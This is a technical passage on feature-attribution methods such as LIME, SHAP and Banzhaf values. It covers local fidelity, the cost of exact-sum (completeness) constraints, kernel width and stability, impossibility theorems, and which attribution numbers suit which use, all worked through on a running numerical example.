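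Ma and colleagues' method and the sliding window both combine attributions from several overlapping games. The grouped version counts the interaction worth 6 twice, once for the group {1,2} and once for feature 3, which accounts for the excess of 6. With windows, the excess also depends on the order of features in the prompt. Moving the null feature from the end to second place raises feature 1's attribution from 7 to 12 and the sum from 17.5 to 23.5, although the move doesn't change the model's output for any set of features.

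## What local fidelity measures and what an exact sum costs in it

LIME's kernel is meant to make the surrogate fit the model closely near the input, and this fit is usually called local fidelity. Forcing the attributions to sum exactly makes the fit worse, and for coin-flip weights a simple formula gives how much worse.

To measure the fit on masked inputs, scale the effective weights so that they sum to 1, then take the weighted average of the squared errors (g(S) − v(S))². The result is hard to compare between models because it depends on the scale of the output. R² solves this by comparing it with the error of the best constant prediction:

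R² = 1 − (error of the surrogate)/(error of the best constant).

A perfect surrogate scores 1, one that does only as well as a constant scores 0, and worse ones score below 0 with no lower limit. *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI* (Burger, 2026) uses the same formula with any stated reference predictor in place of the constant.

### Masked inputs and small changes

A surrogate can fit the masked inputs perfectly and still mispredict the effect of small changes to the input. Suppose a model outputs x₁², the input is 1 and the baseline is 0. Masking evaluates the model only at these two values, so LIME without a penalty gives an attribution of 1, and R² is 1 at every kernel width. But the model's slope at the input is 2. Lowering x₁ to 0.9 reduces the output by 0.19, not by the 0.1 that a slope of 1 would predict.

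Current papers use the same name for both kinds of fit. *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (2026) scores a surrogate on the perturbed samples that LIME generates around an input. *Beyond Linear Surrogates* (2025) draws 50,000 points within a fixed radius of the input and reports the root mean squared error on them.

For images, the difference is large. Tan and colleagues found that the distance from an ImageNet photograph to LIME's masked copies of it is typically about 0.7 times the photograph's norm. Turning half the patches black would produce roughly that distance, since √0.5 ≈ 0.71. A narrow kernel can give more weight to copies with only one patch missing, but even those replace a whole patch. GLIME-Gauss, one of Tan and colleagues' variants, adds random noise to the image instead.

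*s-LIME* fades each patch part of the way towards its baseline value. As the kernel width shrinks, its coefficients approach the model's gradient, if the gradient exists. Decision trees are flat almost everywhere, so a very local s-LIME explanation of one consists of zeros.

If the running example's formula, 2x₁ + 4x₁x₂ + 6x₁x₂x₃, also holds between the baseline and the input, the two kinds of fit agree in the limit. The formula is linear in each feature separately, so its slopes at the input equal the leave-one-out values (12, 10, 6, 0).

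### The price in the running example

At σ = 1, each mask keeps a feature with probability p = 0.731. Scored with these weights, the best constant has an error of 26.89, and the surrogates compare as follows:

| Surrogate | b₀ | Attributions | Error | R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME, unconstrained | −6.83 | 8.13, 6.13, 3.21, 0 | 4.48 | 0.83 |
| Exact sum, free intercept | −2.83 | 6.76, 4.76, 1.84, −1.37 | 5.95 | 0.78 |
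| Exact sum, both ends fixed | 0 | 6.76, 4.76, 1.84, −1.37 | 13.95 | 0.48 |
| Shapley values, free intercept | −2.83 | 6, 4, 2, 0 | 6.55 | 0.76 |
| Shapley values, both ends fixed | 0 | 6, 4, 2, 0 | 14.55 | 0.46 |

Making the surrogate match the model at both the baseline and the input triples LIME's error, but most of the increase comes from changing the intercept. Requiring only an exact sum raises the error by 1.47. Matching the model at both points adds another 8.00, even though the attributions in the second and third rows are the same and only the intercept differs.

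Both amounts have a formula. Because the masks keep features independently, changes to different coefficients add separately to the error. The cheapest way to close the gap is to subtract gap/d from every coefficient, which costs

p(1 − p) · gap²/d = 0.197 · 5.47²/4 = 1.47.

With both ends fixed, the surrogate's average output must lie on the straight line from v(∅) to v(N), at v(∅) + p · [v(N) − v(∅)] = 8.77. The model's average output is h(p) = 5.94, so the squared difference is 8.00.

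The first formula has d in the denominator, so null features make the loss of local fidelity from an exact sum look small. In the 20-feature version of the example, closing the gap reduces local fidelity by only 0.29, even though 85% of the correction goes to null features. Squared error barely reflects this because it penalizes many small errors less than a few large ones.

Requiring an exact sum still lowers R² when the kernel is narrow. As σ approaches zero, only the input and the masks with one feature missing still matter. Unconstrained LIME fits all of these, and its R² approaches 1. With both ends fixed, the attributions approach (8, 6, 2, −4), each 4 below the true drop. The squared errors on the single removals then sum to 4 · 4² = 64, compared with 12² + 10² + 6² = 280 for the best constant, so R² approaches only 1 − 64/280 = 0.77. The Shapley surrogate's R² approaches 0.69.

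### Why no attribution can report every single removal

This limit reflects a conflict between two properties a user might want: that each attribution equals the drop in output when that feature alone is removed, and that the attributions sum to the total change.

Together, the drops count each m(T) once for every member of T, as LIME's coefficients do under a very narrow kernel, whereas v(N) − v(∅) counts it only once. Both requirements can therefore hold only if

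sum over all nonempty T of (|T| − 1) · m(T) = 0.

In the example, the left side is 1 · 4 + 2 · 6 = 16, which is the amount by which the drops' sum of 28 exceeds 12. The condition holds for every model without interactions. If a model has interactions, they have to cancel, as in 2x₁x₂ − x₁x₂x₃, whose drops (1, 1, −1) sum to the correct total of 1.

Zhang, He and colleagues (2022) illustrate the conflict in *Trade-off Between Efficiency and Consistency for Removal-based Explanations* with a system that recommends 4 units of insulin and attributes 1, 1 and 2 units to three test results. A doctor would expect a recommendation of 2 units if the third result were absent, but the model might recommend 3. In that case, the attributions add up exactly to the original recommendation but mispredict the effect of removing the third result.

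Their general theorem is that an explanation can't be interpretable, consistent and efficient for every model. "Consistent" means that the same function explains every masked input. "Efficient" here means that the explanation matches the model on the input it explains, not that it satisfies completeness. The theorem holds because a single function that matches the model on every masked input is the model, so the explanation can be interpretable only if the model already is.

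Some recent work opts for the single removals. *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (2026) studies how many model calls are needed to approximate the effect of removing each passage from a language model's context, for all passages at once. These effects answer the doctor's kind of question, but because of the condition above, they generally don't sum to the combined effect of the passages.

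### The ranking depends on the scoring weights

The comparison at σ = 1 used the same weights for scoring as for fitting LIME, so LIME had to win. Keeping the surrogates fixed and changing only the scoring weights gives these errors:

| Surrogate | Scored at σ = 0.5 | Scored at σ = 1 | All masks equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME, fitted at σ = 1 | 2.01 | 4.48 | 9.65 |
| Both ends fixed, fitted at σ = 1 | 1.30 | 13.95 | 16.61 |
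| Shapley values, both ends fixed | 1.54 | 14.55 | 15.50 |
| Single-removal effects, b₀ = −16 | 0.06 | 14.07 | 53.50 |

At σ = 0.5, the original input has 93% of the weight. LIME's surrogate misses the prediction there by 1.36, while the other three match it, so LIME ranks last. When all masks are weighted equally, the single-removal surrogate ranks last by a wide margin, and the Shapley surrogate overtakes the other surrogate with fixed ends. Under the full Shapley kernel, LIME's error would be infinite because it matches neither end. A claim that one method is more faithful than another is therefore incomplete without the scoring weights.

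Zhang and colleagues compared LIME and SHAP on real models and found that their ranking reversed between film reviews and photographs. They used sentences as the features of IMDb reviews and 16 patches as the features of ImageNet photographs. Their "truthful gap" is the squared error over all masks, weighted equally, minus the part that even a surrogate with interactions of up to three features couldn't remove. That part is the same for every method, so the gap ranks methods by plain squared error. LIME's gap was larger than SHAP's on the reviews (5.34 versus 1.39) but smaller on the photographs (0.74 versus 2.02).

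When all masks are weighted equally, no linear surrogate can fit them better than ordinary least squares. LIME's poorer fit on the reviews must therefore come from its kernel, penalty or another setting, or from sampling noise, not from its inexact sum.

An average over a neighbourhood can also hide a poor fit at its centre. Burger trained a small neural network to separate two interlocking crescents of points, chose 50 inputs near the decision boundary, and fitted a logistic surrogate to 3,000 random points around each. The average squared error on fresh points was 0.054 overall but 0.109 within a distance of 0.3 from the input, where only 4.3% of the points fell. This shows that an overall score may be a poor measure of the fit in the region that an explanation is supposed to describe. It doesn't test LIME's weighting, because Burger's surrogates used no proximity kernel.

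### Width, fit and stability

Most experiments on kernel width date from 2020 to 2023. They measured how well the surrogate fits and whether repeated runs give the same coefficients, and their results for narrow kernels appear to conflict.

In *OptiLIME*, R² falls as the kernel widens because a straight line fits a larger stretch of a curve less well. Widening the kernel also makes the coefficients more stable, since more samples carry appreciable weight. OptiLIME therefore lets the user choose a target R² and searches for the widest kernel that reaches it.

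The developers tried this on a model of mortality risk for 14,407 people, with a target of 0.9. An extra year of age raised the predicted risk by 3.56 points for one person at 65 and by 0.79 points for another at 49. A local explanation should reveal differences like this, but the true local slopes are unknown, so the result can't confirm that the chosen widths were right.

*s-LIME* reports that a very narrow kernel caused the opposite problem, reducing the surrogate for a wine classifier to a constant. For the two wines plotted, R² never exceeded about 0.6, and it didn't always rise or fall steadily with width.

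The ridge penalty explains much of the disagreement, because it shrinks the surrogate's coefficients toward zero when the kernel weights are tiny. The model's outputs contain no measurement noise, and OptiLIME argues that LIME therefore doesn't need a penalty, since its purpose in statistics is to control noise. But in a limited sample of masks, interactions that the surrogate can't represent act much like noise, so a small penalty may still stabilize the coefficients.

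With no penalty and unlimited samples, the running example follows OptiLIME's pattern. R² rises from 0.70 with no kernel to 0.83 at σ = 1 and 0.99 at σ = 0.5. Over the same range, the completeness gap grows from −1.5 to 15.21. Tuning the kernel to reach an R² of 0.9 would give σ ≈ 0.78, where the attributions sum to 21.4 instead of 12. Tuning for fit can therefore make the sum much less accurate.

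Tan and colleagues tested stability on 100 ImageNet images. They ran each method with ten random seeds and compared the 20 highest-ranked patches using the Jaccard index, the number of patches in both lists divided by the number in either. At σ = 0.25, LIME reached only about 0.4 even with more than 2,000 samples, while their variants gave stable results with 200 to 400 samples. LIME's R² was close to zero at σ = 0.25 and σ = 0.5, as one would expect if the penalty had flattened the surrogate. At σ = 5, neither the kernel nor the penalty had much effect on stability.

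Tan and colleagues also explain a single image twice with 16,384 samples at σ = 0.25. LIME's two explanations have a Jaccard index of 0.38, compared with 1.00 for GLIME-Binomial, which flips the biased coins directly, and 0.95 for GLIME-Gauss. The perfect score is weak evidence for the method, because by their formula a patch is missing with a probability of only about one in nine million at this width. For an image with 50 patches, all 16,384 copies together would contain about 0.1 missing patches on average. Two runs would then usually sample only the original image, and they would agree whatever the model does. The comparisons at larger widths are stronger evidence that sampling near the input works better than weighting distant samples.

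s-LIME's developers compared it with LIME on images, time series and tables, choosing for each method the width with the highest average R²:

| Data and model | R², s-LIME | R², LIME |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 images, AlexNet | 0.84 | 0.55 |
| MNIST digits, VGG16 | 0.56 | 0.57 |
| FordA time series, ResNet | 0.73 | 0.10 |
| Compas table, logistic regression | 1.00 | 0.42 |
| Compas table, decision tree | 0.34 | 0.36 |

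These scores measure the fit in each method's own neighbourhood, and s-LIME's neighbourhood can be much smaller, which makes a good fit easier. A fairer test used models whose important features are known. On the Compas logistic regression, s-LIME found all of these features and LIME found about half. On decision trees, the two methods were nearly equal.

No single width worked for a whole model. For three inputs to the same neural network, s-LIME's best widths were 0.0001, 0.003 and 0.02.

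Barrera-Vicent, Paluzo-Hidalgo and Gutiérrez-Naranjo (2023), in *The metric-aware kernel-width choice for LIME*, tested the same width with two distance measures. They explained a random forest trained on a breast cancer table with 30 columns and used an index of coefficient stability that runs up to 100:

| Distance | Width | Stability |
|---|---|---|
| Euclidean | 0.75√d | 99.39 |
| Manhattan | 0.75√d | 9.48 |
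| Manhattan | 0.75d | 99.35 |

The Manhattan distance is the number of changed columns, and the Euclidean distance is the square root of that number. A typical copy has about 22 of the 30 columns changed. Under the paper's kernel formula, such a copy gets a weight of 0.27 with the Euclidean distance and less than a trillionth with the Manhattan distance at the same width. Rescaling the width raises the Manhattan weight to 0.38 and reduces the average difference between the two feature rankings from 8.69 places to 0.19.

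LIME's default explanation of a wide table is close to a global summary, which is easy to reproduce across runs, so the near-perfect stability isn't evidence of a good local fit.

### Models with known answers

A good fit is only indirect evidence that the attributions are right. Rahnama, Bütepage and colleagues (2023), in *Can local explanation techniques explain linear additive models?*, tested the attributions directly on 40 tabular datasets. They trained models whose output, or its log-odds, is a sum of one term per feature, and took those terms as the correct answer. Each method used 5,000 samples per explanation. The average rank correlations with the correct answer were:

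| Model | LIME | SHAP |
|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | 0.885 | 0.920 |
| Logistic regression | 0.258 | 0.212 |
| Naive Bayes | 0.137 | 0.228 |

Which method scores best depends on the model and the measure of similarity. For logistic regression, LIME scores highest on rank correlation, but SHAP scores highest by a small margin on Euclidean similarity. On cosine similarity, a simple method that shuffles one feature at a time scores higher than both.

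These results can't show whether a proximity kernel or an exact sum is more useful, because the models have no interactions, so in principle neither the kernel nor a completeness constraint changes the attributions. Some of the disagreement may not be error. The term wⱼxⱼ measures a feature's contribution relative to a value of zero, while SHAP measures it relative to background data. The two nearly coincide for a numerical column rescaled to an average of zero. But when a category coded as 0 or 1 is absent from the input, its term is zero, while SHAP still assigns its absence a contribution. Rahnama and colleagues did find lower agreement on classification datasets with more categorical features, but categorical features can't be the whole explanation, because SHAP also scored only 0.223 on a spam dataset that has none.

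### Surrogates for language-model inputs

In the largest recent comparison of fit on language-model inputs, LIME fitted better than SHAP. Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025), in *SPEX*, masked words or sentences and scored each surrogate by its R² on 10,000 equally weighted random masks per input. LIME used an exponential kernel and a lasso penalty, which sets some coefficients to zero. For Banzhaf values, they fitted a ridge regression with no kernel.

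| Task and input length | LIME | Banzhaf | SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, 8–15 words | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.62 |
| Sentiment, 32–63 words | 0.67 | 0.68 | −0.25 |
| Sentiment, 1,024–2,047 words | 0.59 | 0.59 | −17.31 |
| HotpotQA questions, 8–15 sentences | 0.38 | 0.38 | −1.09 |
| HotpotQA questions, 64–127 sentences | 0.53 | 0.53 | −0.31 |

LIME and the Banzhaf fit score almost the same in nearly every group, so LIME's kernel made little difference to this score. The comparison mainly shows that a regression fitted to random masks predicts the model's output on random masks better than Shapley values do, and it isn't evidence that proximity weighting works.

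Kang and colleagues say SHAP scores poorly because Shapley values are meant to add up, not to reproduce the model's output on other masks. The running example suggests that the intercept may cause much of the deficit. With all masks equally weighted, the Shapley surrogate with fixed ends has an R² of only 0.03, but refitting its intercept raises this to 0.69, close to the 0.70 of the best linear fit. The intercept could matter more in a long text if the output varies little between random masks, since even a modest offset would then be large relative to that variation. Sampling error in the estimated Shapley values could also contribute to the deficit. Rescoring SHAP with a refitted intercept would show how much of the deficit comes from the attributions.

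Kang and colleagues' method adds interactions to the surrogate. On sentiment texts of 32 to 63 words, its R² was 0.93, compared with 0.67 for LIME. On HotpotQA inputs of 32 to 63 sentences, it was 0.57, compared with 0.44 for LIME. Interactions therefore account for a substantial part of what the linear surrogates miss, and a linear surrogate cannot represent them with any kernel.

Whether a language-model surrogate uses a proximity kernel varies from paper to paper:

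- ContextCite, a method for tracing a generated answer back to passages in its context, gives every mask the same weight. *TracLLM* (2025) accordingly describes it as LIME with a uniform kernel, and found both suboptimal for tracing in long contexts.
- *LAMP* (2025) fits its LIME baseline by ordinary least squares, without a kernel, but deletes only 10% to 30% of the words in each copy. Keeping 80% of the words on average corresponds to σ ≈ 0.85 in the Hamming formula, so the sampling provides the locality.
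- *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) uses an exponential kernel of width 0.25 on whole sentences, with a lasso penalty. Its formula has no intercept, so the surrogate is zero when every sentence is missing.
- *RoPE-LIME* (2026) also fits a weighted surrogate, but to a smaller open model that scores text written by a larger one. A good fit then shows fidelity to the smaller model. The method also normalises its coefficients, so their original sum is lost.

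The sum isn't always exact in methods called KernelSHAP. *Jevidence* (2026) includes a baseline, Kernel SHAP-32, that attributes a decision to parts of a document using 32 masked copies. Its printed formula uses the Shapley kernel but leaves the intercept free and doesn't constrain the total. In the running example, fitting all fourteen interior masks this way gives (5.25, 3.25, 1.25, −0.75). The differences between features are the same as for the Shapley values, but the attributions sum to 9 instead of 12.

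Scores based on removing features also need careful interpretation. *A Formal Methodological Framework for Auditing Robustness and Fidelity in Explainable AI* (2026) reports fidelity after ablating the features that each method ranks highest. With three features ablated, LIME scored 0.984 and SHAP 0.839 for a neural network, while for a boosted-tree model they scored 0.622 and 0.620. The paper interprets LIME's high score as a sign that its top three features matter. But the scores fall as more features are removed, and are nearly equal for the two methods at 82 features, as they would be if they measured agreement with the model's original predictions. If so, LIME's 0.984 means that removing its top three features barely changed the neural network's predictions, and that SHAP found more important features.

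### Equal fit, different attributions

Two surrogates can fit equally well and still rank the features differently. Burger explained a random forest's income predictions for 250 people in census data by fitting LIME's regression to different samples. One sample was made up of real records similar to each person's. For the others, Burger shuffled some or all of these records' columns, which breaks the links between features but keeps each column's values. Burger then scored every surrogate on the 50 most similar records that the model hadn't seen.

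| Samples | Squared error | Error at the input | Top feature changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real neighbours | 0.00642 | 0.043 | – |
| Real neighbours, drawn again | 0.00642 | 0.044 | 8.0% |
| Numerical columns shuffled | 0.00641 | 0.034 | 16.4% |
| All columns shuffled | 0.00656 | 0.034 | 20.4% |
| LIME's own sampling | 0.01718 | 0.089 | 90.0% |

Shuffling every column changed the top feature for a fifth of the people, compared with 8% when Burger only redrew the sample. The shuffling raised the error by only about 2%, so these explanations couldn't have been distinguished by a score for fit.

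LIME's own sampling did much worse on both measures of error. A separate check flagged 36% of its samples as unusual, compared with 10% of real records. Its samples also cover a wider range than the real neighbours, so Burger doesn't attribute the poorer fit to any single cause. The records used for scoring also resemble the neighbours used to fit the other surrogates, which gives those surrogates an advantage.

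## Whether attributions need to add up exactly

Surrogates that fit equally well can give different attributions, so a user might reasonably ask for an exact sum in addition to a good fit. Supporters of completeness give several reasons for this, some much better than others.

### The case for an exact sum

The best reason to require an exact sum is that nothing gets lost or counted twice. A linear rule that is complete in every game must count each interaction coefficient exactly once, whereas LIME at σ = 1 counts a three-way interaction 1.6 times. This guarantee applies to the rule, but an exact sum in a single explanation proves much less because errors can cancel, as in the sampled KernelSHAP fit that gave (7, 5, 3, −3).

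A known total also helps when an explanation lists only the top features. A reader who sees Shapley values of 6 and 4 and knows that the total is 12 can work out that the remaining features contribute 2 in total. LIME's two largest coefficients at σ = 1 are 8.13 and 6.13, which add up to 14.26, more than the total of 12, so the reader can't tell how much the unlisted features contribute.

Complete attributions have the same unit as the output, such as dollars or log-odds, but this is not a reason to require completeness, because Banzhaf values and leave-one-out effects have that unit too. Completeness matters only if someone wants to read the attributions as shares of a whole, and negative attributions make that reading awkward.

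Exact sums are also easy to check, since this takes two runs of the model. For integrated gradients, a mismatch can reveal that the calculation used too few integration steps. For KernelSHAP the check is worthless, because the method's constraints force the sum to be right. Sarpong and Commey point out that complete methods pass the check trivially, while all other methods are penalised.

Finally, a complete method gives the same total however the analyst groups the features, but the shares can change. If features 1 and 2 of the running example are merged, the combined feature has a Shapley value of 9, although the separate values were 6 and 4. Kumar and colleagues describe a similar problem with duplicate features in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*. Suppose the output is 6 when features A and B are both known and 0 otherwise, so each gets 3.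 If the data also contain C, an exact copy of B that can stand in for it, the attributions become 4 for A and 1 each for B and C. Both explanations add up to 6, and the predictions on real data are the same.

### How people divide credit

Lundberg and Lee compared SHAP with human judgement by asking people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, to divide credit in two simple cases:

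- Thirty people explained why the patient with both a fever and a cough in the earlier example gets a sickness score of 2.
- Fifty-two people divided $5 among three men who had answered 5, 4 and 0 questions correctly. The group earned a dollar for each correct answer by its best member.

The Shapley values are 1 and 1 in the first case and $3, $2 and $0 in the second. Lundberg and Lee report that human answers agreed much more closely with SHAP than with LIME or DeepLIFT, a complete method for neural networks.

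This is some evidence about how people divide a total when asked to. But asking them to assign credit for $5 already suggests that the parts should add up to $5. The paper also gives only the most common answer in each case, not how many people chose it.

A more serious limitation is that neither case has an interaction among more than two players. Without such interactions, Banzhaf and Shapley values are identical, so LIME with no kernel and no penalty would also have given 1 and 1 in one case and $3, $2 and $0 in the other. The study is therefore evidence against the LIME settings that Lundberg and Lee used, but it can't distinguish a rule whose attributions always add up from one whose attributions only sometimes do.

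It also did not test whether the explanations were useful. Kumar and colleagues cite an experiment by Weerts and colleagues that found no evidence that SHAP helped people judge whether a prediction was correct. They also cite research by Kaur and colleagues, in which many data scientists misunderstood SHAP's output but still relied on it to decide whether a model was ready for use.

### Guessing about small changes

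The main theoretical argument against completeness concerns a different use of attributions, predicting what happens when a feature changes slightly. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that complete and linear methods can fail to do better than guessing at such predictions.

"Linear" has a narrower meaning here than in Shapley's axioms. If the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, then feature j's attribution must depend only on its own function fⱼ. Combined with completeness, this means that the attribution has to be

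fⱼ(xⱼ) − the average of fⱼ over the baseline distribution.

This formula depends on the value of fⱼ at the input but not on its slope. With an input of 1 and a baseline of 0, the model 2x rises steadily from 0 to 2. A second model rises as 4x until x = 0.75, then falls as 6 − 4x, so it also goes from 0 to 2. The feature gets an attribution of 2 in both models, but a small increase in the feature raises the first model's output and lowers the second's.

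The proof generalises this trick. Bilodeau and colleagues fix any behaviour they like in an interval around the input, attach a straight line outside it, and tilt the line until the average over the baseline produces the attribution they want. The theorem makes two assumptions:

- the baseline distribution has some weight outside the interval in question;
- the set of possible models includes these piecewise-linear extensions, as it does for reasonably large neural networks with ReLU units, which compute piecewise-linear functions.

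Now consider any test that uses only the attributions to decide between two local behaviours, such as rising and falling. Its specificity is the lowest probability of a correct answer over all models with the first behaviour, and its sensitivity is the same for the second. The theorem states that

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity.

A coin flip meets the bound with equality. These are worst-case probabilities, so a user who knows only that the model is a large network has no guarantee of doing better than chance. The theorem doesn't imply that SHAP is wrong half the time on real models.

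Bilodeau and colleagues also give an average-case result for a simple family of models, axⁿ − x at the input 1, where a is drawn from a standard normal distribution. If the average of xⁿ over the baseline is between 1/2 and 1, the attribution and the slope have opposite signs for 25% to 50% of the models. The proof also requires the baseline's mean to be zero, but the statement of the result omits this condition.

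Their experiments covered five tabular and three image datasets, with ten neural networks trained on each. They varied one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range and tested how well attributions predicted either the direction of the output's change or whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and integrated gradients did about as well as guessing in almost every case. Gradients, LIME and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input, sometimes did much better on tabular data, but no method did well on images.

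### Whether completeness is to blame

The LIME in these experiments samples points near the input by adding a small amount of random noise, rather than by using masks, and fits a linear model to the results. LIME with masks would have failed on the two models above, because it evaluates them only at 0 and 1, where they agree. Giving up completeness therefore avoids the problem only if the analyst also samples near the input.

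Even local information isn't enough to make an explanation informative if the model could be anything. In *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) consider all the models that a user thinks possible and that match the observed prediction. They call an explanation informative if it reduces the number of ways in which these models could label a random sample of inputs. SHAP is uninformative when the model could be any decision tree, and gradients are uninformative when it could be any differentiable function. Both become informative if the user knows that the model is simple enough, such as a shallow tree or a function with small slopes and little curvature.

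*Feature Attribution from First Principles* (Taimeskhanov and Garreau, 2025) gives a related result for smooth models. If a method is complete and linear, gives unused features zero, and changes little when the model changes little, then each attribution must equal the feature's slope times its distance from the baseline, plus a remainder bounded by the model's curvature. Complete attributions therefore do reveal the slopes of a nearly linear model. The remainder is large in the running example, where the slopes at the input are (12, 10, 6, 0) and the Shapley values are (6, 4, 2, 0).

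Taimeskhanov and Garreau conclude that completeness and the null-feature condition are too restrictive, and keep only linearity. They build attributions for complicated models from those of simple box-shaped functions. But without the null-feature condition, a feature the model doesn't use can receive a nonzero attribution. In one of their versions, a feature's attribution is the model's average output with that feature held fixed. For the model x₁ on the unit square, this gives the unused second feature an attribution of 1/2.

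### Ranking features

*WeightedSHAP* (Kwon and Zou, 2022) gives up completeness to rank features better. Kwon and Zou argue that a ranking doesn't need an exact total, because multiplying every attribution by the same positive number leaves the order unchanged.

WeightedSHAP first finds a feature's average marginal contribution to coalitions of each size, then takes a weighted average over the sizes. Equal weights give the Shapley value. The method tries 13 sets of weights, including equal ones, and keeps the set that does best on a chosen test. In the paper's experiments, the test reveals the features in order of absolute attribution, records how far the output is from the original prediction after each one, and adds up these distances.

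In a simulation with 100 correlated features, WeightedSHAP scored 0.77 and the Shapley value 1.65, where lower is better. On a dataset of aerofoil measurements, the ten features that WeightedSHAP ranked highest gave a mean squared error of 0.53, lower than the Shapley ranking achieved with any number of features.

WeightedSHAP can't do worse than equal weights on the test that selects its weights, because equal weights are among the options. The aerofoil result is better evidence because it uses a different, though closely related, measure. The simulated model is linear, so all the weightings would agree with a fixed baseline. They differ because Kwon and Zou replace missing features with values predicted from the known ones, which makes correlated features interact.

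The argument about multiplication also works in reverse. Someone who likes the WeightedSHAP ranking can multiply the attributions by one positive factor to make them add up exactly, provided their sum has the right sign and isn't close to zero. Good rankings and exact sums are therefore usually compatible, even when the Shapley value gives a poor ranking.

In the running example, LIME with the Hamming-distance kernel ranks the features in the same order as the Shapley values at every width, although the sum of its attributions varies from 10.5 to 28. LIME and the Shapley values both score 16 on Kwon and Zou's test. Fixing both ends of a very narrow LIME fit makes the sum exact but gives (8, 6, 2, −4). The unused feature, at −4, then ranks third by absolute size, and the score worsens to 22.

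Other critics of Shapley rankings use different standards. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) calls a feature relevant if it occurs in at least one irreducible rule that explains the prediction, and proves that Shapley values can rank irrelevant features above relevant ones. Since null features get zero, an "irrelevant" feature ranked this way must still affect the output for some masks. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that no ranking of strongly correlated features can be faithful, stable and complete, but "complete" here is a property of the ranking and doesn't require attributions to add up exactly.

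### Outcomes that resist division

Kumar and colleagues also question whether dividing an outcome among its causes makes sense at all. They borrow an example from the social-science literature on explanation. A beetle grows long wings if the temperature is right and it has either of two mutations. To explain the long wings of a beetle with both mutations, people prefer to cite the temperature, because neither mutation was necessary. Kumar and colleagues consider this preference incompatible with splitting the outcome among all three causes.

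The Shapley value gives the temperature 2/3 and each mutation 1/6, so it still ranks the temperature first. The leave-one-out effects are 1, 0 and 0, which match the human explanation and add up to exactly 1. The example is therefore an objection to how the Shapley value divides interactions, not to completeness.

Their other example is a product of independent features that each average zero. Every feature gets an equal share of the output, whatever its value. With two features at 1 and 10, each gets 5, but increasing the first by one adds 10 to the output, while increasing the second by one adds only 1. An equal split is a reasonable division of credit, since removing either feature makes the output zero, but it is useless for choosing which feature to change.

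### No explanation fits everywhere

Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, treat LIME, KernelSHAP and six other methods as ways of approximating the model with a surrogate. The methods differ in the neighbourhood they use and in how they measure error. Each surrogate of a given type has a worst-case error over all inputs, and the paper's "no free lunch" theorem uses the smallest of these errors as a bound. However well a surrogate fits one neighbourhood, there is another where its largest error is at least as large as this bound.

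Every surrogate has an error of at least this size at some point, so the proof only needs to choose a neighbourhood that contains that point. In the running example, the linear surrogate with the smallest worst-case error across all masks has attributions of (6.67, 4.67, 0.67, 0) and misses by up to 2.67.

This counts equally against claims that LIME or SHAP is the most faithful method in general. It does not apply to linear models, where one surrogate can fit everywhere. The neighbourhood with the large error also may not matter to any user.

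The experiments are more useful for choosing a method. Han and colleagues took the features each method considered least important and either set them to zero or added random noise. If a method picks these features well, changing them should barely affect the prediction. LIME, KernelSHAP and integrated gradients did best when features were set to zero, while gradients and SmoothGrad did best when noise was added. LIME and KernelSHAP did best on the same test even though, of the two, only KernelSHAP is complete, so the type of change mattered more than whether the attributions add up exactly.

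### What each use requires

The disagreement is easier to resolve for a particular use. If the running example's formula also holds for values between baseline and input, the main uses call for different numbers:

| Use | What matters | Exact sum? | Running example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dividing a score among causes | accounting for the whole change from a stated baseline | essential | 6, 4, 2, 0 |
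| Predicting a small change | the slope at the input | unnecessary | 12, 10, 6, 0 |
| Ranking features | the order, by a stated test | unnecessary | 1, 2, 3, 4 |
| Debugging | whether the model uses a feature at all | insufficient | uses 1, 2 and 3 |

For division, an exact sum is essential but leaves many possible splits, so the analyst also needs a reason for the chosen one.

Advice to rejected loan applicants has to be based on the effects of changes they can make. *Feature Responsiveness Scores* (2024) tested explanations for 23,459 people whom a credit model had rejected. SHAP highlighted monthly income in 48.1% of its explanations, but changing income alone could have reversed the decision in only 20.6% of those cases. The paper found similar problems with LIME and concluded that neither method reliably helps people obtain a different decision.

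Someone debugging a model may wrongly take a zero attribution as proof that the model ignores a feature. In the model 3x₁ + x₂ − 2x₁x₂, feature 2 adds 1 when feature 1 is absent and subtracts 1 when feature 1 is present, so its Shapley value is zero even though it always changes the output. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials that interpreted Shapley values near zero as showing that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on the hazard ratio, a measure of survival.

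For questions like this, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend changing the feature and running the model again. They estimate that about 20,000 runs would be enough to tell, with over 90% probability, whether small changes to a group of ten features can shift the output by more than 1%. The estimate assumes a limit on how steeply the output can change. Testing one feature at a time takes far fewer runs, and two pairs would be enough in the example above.

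### Reporting a LIME explanation

Whatever the use, readers need to know how the analyst produced the numbers. Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist and complete it for SHAP and integrated gradients, but not for LIME. Suppose the running example is an image with four patches, and an analyst explains it with the package's defaults. The coefficients and fit below assume unlimited copies and no penalty:

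| Item | What to report for LIME |
|---|---|
| 1. Model and output | the model, its training data and the class score, here 12 |
| 2. Features and display | four patches, how the software drew them, and signed coefficients |
| 3. Baseline | the colour that replaces a masked patch, and the output with all patches masked, here 0 |
| 4. Perturbations | each patch kept with probability 1/2; cosine distance; width 0.25 |
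| 5. Sampling | 1,000 copies, including the original image |
| 6. Axioms | symmetry and linearity hold with enough copies; completeness and the null-feature condition fail |
| 7. Approximation | ridge penalty of 1, random seeds, and variation between runs |
| 8. Sanity check | whether the explanation changes when the model's weights are random |
| 9. Fit and stability | weighted R², here 0.79, and how much the coefficients change for similar images |
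| 10. Known failures | masked images may look unlike anything in the training data |

The checklist doesn't explicitly cover the distance measure, kernel width or penalty, which can change LIME's coefficients completely. It covers which axioms fail, but not by how much. With the intercept and the two end outputs, readers could calculate the size of the failure from LIME's coefficients. Here, they would find that the sum is 3.89 too high.
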